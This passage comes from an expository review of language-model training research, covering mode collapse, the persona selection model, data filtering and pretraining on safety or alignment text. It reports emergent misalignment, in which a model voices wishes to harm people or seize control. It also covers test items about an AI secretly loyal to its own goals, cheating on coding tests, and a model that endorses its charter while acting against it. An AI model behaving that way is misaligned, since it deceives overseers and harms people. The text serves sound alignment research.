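π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^γ · exp(r_true(x,y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which favours answers that were already likely. Take three equally good jokes and an invented α of 0.5:

| Joke | Reference model | β = 0.5 (γ = 2) | β = 0.1 (γ = 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
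| A | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.004 |

Without the bias, all three would keep their original probabilities. To test for it, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct, and found that raters called the more typical answer more helpful (α = 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model that measured typicality). This is good evidence that the bias exists. But they estimated α from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer, so the estimate doesn't show how strongly the bias sharpens a real model. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that collecting more ratings wouldn't remove the bias, and that some models are more varied than their target.

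Raters' taste can't be the only cause, because Olmo's Think version lost most of its variety during SFT, before any preference training. Elias isn't a typical name either, since it's rare in novels and in Olmo's pretraining text. Of the 78,958 stories in Olmo's post-training data, only 3,053 contain any of the 11 words. The share of stories that do rises from 3.0% in the SFT data to 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data.

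*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) calls this an end-to-end attribution of the pattern to its source documents. That goes too far, because Hamilton and Mimno didn't retrain a model without those stories, and they conclude that frequency alone doesn't explain the pattern. They speculate that alignment steers models away from the copyrighted characters and adult content in many of the other stories, which leaves the lighthouse keeper as a safe choice. Other models wrote many of Olmo's training answers, so Olmo may also have picked up Elias from them.

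### Getting variety back

The easiest way to get more varied answers is to change the prompt. When asked five times for a joke about coffee, a model may tell the same joke five times. *Verbalized Sampling* instead asks the model for five jokes at once, with a probability for each. Even when the model gives its most likely response, that response is now a list of several different jokes. In creative writing, this method made responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied and recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety.

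The stated probabilities may add little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that simply asking for many answers worked about as well. When GPT-4o gave as many as 100 answers to simple questions, its coverage was 92.8% with the plain request and 87.2% with a version that also asked for probabilities. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that prompting reliably increases variety. These results count against Karouzos and colleagues' statement that the problem "cannot be addressed at inference time alone". Their evidence was that switching off step-by-step reasoning didn't help.

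Adding randomness, usually by raising the temperature, helps less. A higher temperature flattens the output distribution before the program draws a token. Milička and colleagues found that temperature had no systematic effect on style. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) shows why raising it can fail for simulated respondents. When the task called for an even choice between options, more than 94% of calls produced the same option. For some prompts, the favoured option was over a million times as probable as its rival. A temperature of 2 would only reduce million-to-one odds to a thousand to one. A researcher who simulates 1,000 voters one at a time may get the same answer 1,000 times, so it is better to ask the model for the distribution.

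Other remedies change the training. GX-Chen et al. rescale the rewards so that the optimal policy covers all good answers. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* divides each answer's reward by its probability, which favours rare good answers. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains a model with special tokens that produce different kinds of answer. *PRISM* (2026) also makes variety controllable, and reports that this keeps a model exploring different solutions during later reinforcement learning on math and code.

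### When a normative shift is a fault

Post-training an assistant is largely meant to produce this shift. A user who asks whether "seaplane" is a word wants the correct answer, and someone who asks how to respond to an insulting offer is usually better served by sensible advice than by a prediction of how they would retaliate. In code, less variety is mostly an improvement if the lost answers were wrong.

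The same shift is a fault when a model is used to simulate people. A simulated patient who always reasons calmly is poor practice for a psychiatrist, and simulated voters who behave like ideal citizens could make a bad policy look popular. Refusals also distort survey results by leaving out answers the model could have given. Researchers can miss these errors if they check their simulations only in situations where people follow the norm. Shapira and colleagues recommend base models for repeated interactions and aligned models for one-shot choices, but the leading commercial models have no public base versions.

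Narrowing is harder to judge on contested questions, because it can be a fault even when each answer is reasonable. On prompts about values and controversial topics, Olmo's Think version lost 78% of its variety. A balanced answer may serve one reader well, but if millions of people get nearly the same one, the model favours one way of framing the issue. The measure of variety can't show which views disappeared, and Karouzos and colleagues note that a model could keep its variety while dropping a viewpoint entirely.

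Ordinary users can need both kinds of answer in one conversation. Someone selling a house may ask what price would be fair and then how the buyer will react to a second refusal. The first answer is a norm, and the second is a prediction about a person with a history of offers, the kind of prediction aligned models did worst at. Asking the model to predict what a real person would do is unlikely to fix this, since aligned models won only 3 of 108 comparisons when Shapira and colleagues prompted them to do that.

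## Can safety and character be set during pretraining?

An aligned model that expects people to behave decently seems to answer as a particular character. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that this character originates in pretraining, when a model learns to simulate the many characters in its training text, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems. In their account, post-training then refines one of these, the Assistant, which is the character users talk to. All three work at Anthropic, and they credit the idea to earlier writers.

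If the account is right, pretraining text affects how an assistant behaves as well as what it knows, and developers could improve the assistant by changing the characters in that text. Several teams have tried this. Others have removed dangerous knowledge from the text or added examples of refusal.

### Training examples as evidence about a character

According to the persona selection model, each training example is evidence about who is speaking. Training the Assistant on an answer to a prompt makes it more like the kinds of character who would give that answer.

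Suppose the Assistant could be one of three characters, and the training answer contains a security flaw that the user didn't ask for. With invented numbers, Bayes' rule gives:

| Character | Probability before | Chance of writing the flaw | After one example | After two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful and honest | 0.95 | 0.001 | 0.10 | Below 0.01 |
| Careless | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
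| Malicious | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.86 |

Each new probability is the old one multiplied by that character's chance of writing the flaw, then divided by the total so that the column sums to one. After two examples, the malicious character is by far the most likely, and it would also do harm in conversations unrelated to code.

This is how Marks and colleagues explain emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave worse in general. In the best-known case, described by Betley and colleagues in 2025, fine-tuning on insecure code led a model to express wishes to harm people or take over the world. Narrow training can also cause broad changes that aren't malicious. After training on old-fashioned names for birds, a model stated that the United States has 38 states, as a 19th-century writer might have.

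Now suppose the user asks for insecure code. All three characters would write it about equally often, so the probabilities would hardly change. This matches experiments in which models trained on the same insecure answers did not become broadly misaligned when the training prompts requested them. That result is hard to explain if the model merely learns to produce bad text, because the text is identical in both cases.

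Some evidence also comes from inside the network. Wang and colleagues found a feature in GPT-4o that is more active in misaligned versions of the model. Strengthening or weakening it changes how badly those versions behave. The same feature responds to quotations from morally dubious characters in pretraining text.

Human-like self-description is weaker evidence of pretraining's influence. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote of "our ancestors" and "our biology". Such phrases needn't come from pretraining, because people who write example answers for SFT may use them too. Post-training is a less likely explanation for another case, in which a Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie.

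### What the account leaves open

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the Assistant character explains. The views they describe range from the model as a "shoggoth", an alien creature with goals of its own that wears the Assistant as a mask, to the model as an operating system, which has no goals and only runs the characters that do. A third possibility is that post-training creates a simple mechanism for choosing between characters. A model trained to hold users' attention might switch characters until one succeeds. The whole system would then pursue attention even if none of its characters wanted it.

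The evidence doesn't settle the matter. Without its chat template, Claude Opus 4.6 continued a request for a poem about cats as if it were part of a data file, much as a base model would. A hidden agent with steady aims should have left more of a trace. But in another test, a user's unfinished message promised a harmless task if a coin landed heads and a harmful one if it landed tails. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Over many versions of this test, its base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability. So post-training had changed how the model continues text outside the Assistant's turn, which a strict reading of the theory doesn't predict.

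Critics who favour the shoggoth view object that understanding the character a model plays does not reveal what the underlying model will do. Models also make mistakes that no human character would make, which is another difficulty for the theory. Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out in its reasoning that 3 + 5 = 8, told the user that this was incorrect, and then said it was correct after all. Marks and colleagues reply that the model tried and failed to simulate a competent character, like an author who gives a fictional scientist the wrong boiling point for water. They may be right, but this defence makes the theory hard to refute, since any strange behaviour can be explained as a failed simulation.

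Reinforcement learning could also make the theory less accurate over time. Programs have learned to play chess at a superhuman level without seeing a single human game, so goal-directed behaviour doesn't require characters learned from text. Marks and colleagues' intuition is that their account became no less useful in 2025, when developers greatly expanded post-training.

The theory is easier to test through its predictions about training data. If pretraining supplies the characters, changing the pretraining text should change the finished assistant.

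### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

The simplest way to change pretraining is to remove data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about biology that could help people make weapons. They pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. A keyword filter flagged every document that contained at least two suspicious terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents, and the strictest version of the method dropped them all. A milder version sent flagged documents from the last 50 billion tokens to a classifier, which cleared about half of them for training. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as training.

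The team tested the models with multiple-choice questions on related but harmless biology. On the original test, always choosing the longest answer gave the right answer 46% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The team therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version that scores each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. Filtering did not reduce their general knowledge.

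Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore the filtered models' missing knowledge, though it quickly undid a safeguard that the team had added, for comparison, after pretraining. The filtered models were also resistant to much longer retraining on the missing subject.

However, filtered models still answered dangerous questions well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, because filtering doesn't train a model to refuse. A model trained to refuse has the opposite weakness, because it usually still contains the dangerous information and can stop refusing. The post-training safeguard did help when the answer was in the prompt, so the two methods partly compensate for each other's weaknesses.

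O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding documents with deliberately false biology. This worked no better than filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the test. The team suspects the documents taught the models enough about the field to guess better.

### Teaching refusal in the first stage

Removing text works less well when the aim is good behaviour. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) rated web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) and pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections of them. They had a language model rewrite the moderately harmful pages to explain the harm. For example, a page with a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. They turned the worst pages into dialogues in which an assistant declines a request and says why, and also rewrote these dialogues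 as moral lessons.

All the models then went through the same instruction tuning, which included safety examples. Afterward, almost none of them carried out harmful requests. Differences between the models appeared only after the team fine-tuned them on school math problems.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests carried out after math training |
|---|---|
| Unselected web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
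| Safest pages and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with refusals and moral lessons | 20.0% |
| All of these, with warning tags | 8.4% |

The warning tags are special tokens that mark harmful passages during pretraining. A program can later steer the model by discarding continuations that are likely to lead to a tag. Some of the last improvement may therefore come from steering. But the tags needed to be in the pretraining text. When the team introduced them only in fine-tuning, the rate was about 30%.

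The model trained on only the safest pages did worse than the one trained on everything. Maini and colleagues think it had never learned to recognise harmful text. Their explanation fits the earlier evidence that models learn to recognise harmful requests during pretraining. It doesn't contradict the biology study, because a model can recognise a request for a weapon without knowing how to build one.

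### Stories about well-behaved AI

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested the persona idea more directly by changing how the pretraining text describes AI. Much of the text about AI, from science fiction to safety research, describes systems that deceive people or seize power. A model that learns to play an AI assistant might copy that behavior.

The team compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters. One trained on ordinary text, and another on text without most discussion of AI. The other two trained on text with added invented articles, stories and lecture transcripts about AI systems, which behaved badly in one model's texts and well in the other's. These additions made up about 1% of the training text. The test had 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers'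 goals or secretly loyal to the designing AI's own goals. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned option.

| Pretraining text | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Without most text about AI | 31% | 22% |
| With badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| With well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The drop from 45% to 9% looks less impressive because the team wrote the documents around the article questions, with about 2,800 documents on well-behaved AI for each question. They wrote none for the textbook questions, and the drop there was just as steep, so the model had not simply memorised the right choices. Still, the textbook questions have the same format and similar themes, so answering them well is a modest form of generalisation.

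All four models then went through SFT and DPO on data like Olmo 3's, including its safety examples. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, and the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose it 9% of the time. The gap between them had narrowed from 36 points to 25. The finished models trained on added documents scored 2 to 4 points lower on average in tests of general ability.

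Some of the results are hard to explain if models simply copy characters from their pretraining data. After post-training, the model pretrained on examples of badly behaved AI was less misaligned than the ordinary one. Perhaps bad behaviour is easier to train away when a model represents it clearly, which would also explain why Maini's safest pages were not enough. Examples of well-behaved AI also failed to protect models against emergent misalignment. If post-training just selected from the available characters, a stronger good character should have offered some protection.

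### The same documents in a stronger model

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested these documents on a model similar to the company's reasoning model o4-mini. One copy trained on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI, another on 230,000 about badly behaved AI, and a third skipped this step.

| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters | Similar to o4-mini |
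| Added text | About 5.5 billion tokens, or 0.5 billion in the late versions | About 0.34 billion tokens |
| When added | Throughout base training, or near its end | After pretraining only |
| Mixed with other text | Yes | No |
| Post-training | SFT and DPO, with safety examples | SFT and reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, without safety training |
| Tests | Questions with two options | The same questions, plus chat and agent tests |

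On the two-option questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, although the gaps were smaller than in the original study. The effect mostly disappeared in the chat tests, where the models trained on good and bad examples scored about the same on all but two. The model trained on good examples behaved better in a blackmail scenario but worse on a benchmark about concern for human well-being. Both models did at least as well as the one trained without the documents.

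On average, the three models did not differ significantly in the agent tests, which included coding problems that a model could solve only by cheating. OpenAI suggests that any text about AI alignment, good or bad, may make the subject more prominent in the model and so help it learn good behaviour later.

The amount of text probably doesn't explain the weaker result. When Tice and colleagues added about 0.5 billion tokens of the documents at the very end of base training, the model chose the misaligned option 15.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2% when the documents appeared throughout. OpenAI's model had far more capable post-training, and its reinforcement learning may have overwritten the effect. Scores on most of the chat tests improved as reinforcement learning went on, whichever documents the model had seen.

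OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, so its study can't show whether such documents make safety training work better, which is what Tice and colleagues recommend them for. The most important difference between the studies is in their tests. Their results point in the same direction on the questions they share, but only OpenAI also tested realistic tasks, which the smaller models could not have done. So there is decent evidence that such documents change how a model answers questions close to its training text, but so far none that they make an agent safer when it carries out realistic tasks.

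### When later examples point the other way

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why the effect is fragile. The researchers invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages under a charter that tells them to share out the work fairly and never mentions price. They trained models with up to 110 billion parameters on documents about either clerks who follow this charter or clerks who always hire the cheapest crew. They then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 assignments in which the fair choice was also the cheapest, and tested them on assignments in which it was not.

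| Midtraining documents | Fine-tuning examples | Choices that fit the documents |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | All fit both motives | 90% |
| Charter | 2% favour the cheapest crew | 13% |
| Cheapest crew | All fit both motives | 92% |
| Cheapest crew | 2% favour the charter | 46% |

Just 164 fine-tuning examples overrode 190 million tokens of documents. The other fine-tuning examples fit both motives equally well, so only these 164 exceptions show which motive to follow. They also have the same form as the test, which helps explain their effect.

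In conversation, the overridden model still recited and endorsed the charter as often as before. A developer who checked its values by asking about them would have found nothing wrong. When the team replaced SFT with reinforcement learning in a smaller model, the charter documents again had little effect on its choices. This model sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its written reasoning and then hired the cheapest crew.

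In another test, fine-tuning demonstrated only five of the charter's seven rules. Midtraining on the whole charter raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in the largest model, but only from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter model. The gain shrank when the documents described these two rules without showing anyone follow them. These results come mostly from one artificial task and single training runs, and Baines and colleagues expect that leading developers have better methods.

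### Safety text at the end of pretraining

The text a model trains on just before post-training can matter even when its effect doesn't show at first. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model after 49 billion tokens of pretraining, then trained each copy on another 500 million tokens of a single kind of text. All six then went through the same SFT to teach refusal and the same DPO to improve helpfulness.

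After SFT, the copies refused harmful requests about equally often. The team then measured how much of this refusal DPO removed:

erosion = refusal rate after SFT − refusal rate after DPO

| Set of harmful requests | Web text last | Safety text last |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 points | 8.4 points |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 points | 27.8 points |
| XSTest | 51.9 points | 35.7 points |
| Average | 32.2 points | 24.0 points |

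Safety text also helped preserve refusal when the team used reinforcement learning to teach the models to find greatest common divisors. Refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web-text model and 6.1 points in the safety-text model, although both learned the arithmetic equally well.

General normative text offered no consistent protection, even though it contained more explicit refusals than the safety text. It included guidelines for models, discussions of alignment and surveys of people's values, while the safety text consisted of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts. This difference may be the important one, because models seem to learn more from seeing a specific case judged than from reading a principle. The moral lessons that worked for Maini and colleagues also began with particular harmful requests, and the charter documents worked better when they showed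 someone following a rule.

The position of the safety text also mattered, since most of the protection vanished when another 500 million tokens of web text came after it. The effect shrank as the safety text became a smaller share of training. It was 9.1 points when the safety text was about 1% as long as the earlier pretraining, 3.0 points at 0.1% (uncertain enough that it could be zero), and about 0.5 points at 0.01%. If the share is what matters, a model with as much pretraining as Olmo 3 might need 6 to 60 billion tokens of safety text.

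The safety-text model also refused more harmless requests and lost about 0.9 points on tests of general ability, and a separate classifier rated its output as barely less harmful. The experiment is good evidence that late pretraining affects how fast refusal erodes, but training on this kind of text wouldn't necessarily make a better assistant.

### An assistant in the pretraining text

Two newer projects go beyond adding documents by inserting judgments into the ordinary text. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues argue that training only on safe text isn't enough, because a model can combine harmless facts into harmful advice. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on text that included, at regular intervals, short comments on the safety of the text so far. The models became better at recognising unsafe text and harder to turn towards harmful behaviour.

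*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) added reflections in the future assistant's voice to about 10% of the pretraining documents, split evenly by length between harmful and harmless ones. A separate model read each of these documents up to a random point and then wrote a first-person reflection of about 53 tokens, based on a written constitution of values. A special token marked each reflection as the assistant's, and the same token later opened the assistant's turns in conversation.

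The team pretrained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. Some received the reflections throughout pretraining and others only at the end, with the same total amount of material and the same post-training. The team then tested them on moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted, such as whether to report faked results in a trial of a life-saving drug. Early reflections reduced risky choices by about 19 percentage points more than late ones. In a smaller model with less pretraining, this advantage was only about 4 points, so small experiments may underestimate the benefit of starting early. Late reflections worked at least as well as early ones for refusing harmful requests.

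The advantage in the dilemmas appeared only when the SFT answers used in post-training expressed the same character as the reflections, which the team calls persona binding. To check that some of the character came from pretraining, they removed every SFT example that cited certain articles of the constitution. The model with early reflections still cited those articles 21% as often as it did after full SFT, while a model without reflections never cited them. In small-scale trials, third-person comments and plain summaries did little to teach the constitution, which also suggests that the first-person character mattered.

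These findings support the persona selection model, but Minder and colleagues go too far when they conclude that post-training "cannot install values that were not learned in pretraining". In the trading study, models that had never seen the invented charter learned its five demonstrated rules perfectly from fine-tuning. Perhaps following a rule in familiar situations doesn't count as having a value. But the reflection study's evidence for deeper values is also limited, because the team inferred them from the probabilities models assigned to fixed options, and small models often hedge when they answer freely.

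The timing results also seem to conflict with those of Tice and colleagues, who got most of the benefit from late documents. One possible reason is that their documents closely resembled the test questions, while the dilemmas required the models to apply the constitution to new situations, which may depend more on an early start.

### Habit or necessity?

Developers still mostly teach knowledge first and norms later. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a typical example. The developers filtered adult content, sensitive personal data and duplicates out of the pretraining text. They then taught norms by training a separate copy of the base model for safety and using it as one of two teachers for the final model.

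Developers leave safety and character to post-training largely out of habit, or at least convenience. The next-token loss works the same way on a moral reflection as on a chemistry textbook, and the experiments with refusals, stories and reflections show that norms introduced during pretraining can affect the finished model. The reasons to wait until post-training are mostly practical. Each of Tice and colleagues' pretraining runs took about 20,000 hours of processor time on Nvidia H100 chips, for models far smaller than the leading ones. A developer who changes a rule about medical advice would rather repeat a few days of post-training than pretrain the model again.

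A model seems to need some knowledge before it learns a norm, because it has to know what the norm is about. Training on only the safest pages left a model less able to handle harmful requests. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared introducing safety measures after 0%, 20% and 60% of the pretraining tokens. Under ordinary text generation, the models' safety often held up best through later training when the measures began after 20% or 60%. Starting at 0% worked better when a program steered the output towards safety. So some knowledge may need to come first, but nothing suggests that norms have to wait until pretraining is over.

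Teaching norms at the end of training is harder to do without. No study here shows that values from pretraining can withstand later training that contradicts them, and even harmless training can weaken them. When Minder and colleagues fine-tuned their finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples, the models with early reflections still handled the dilemmas better than the others, but worse than before. Compliance with harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60% across all the models, including those with early reflections. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples brought compliance back to about 2%.
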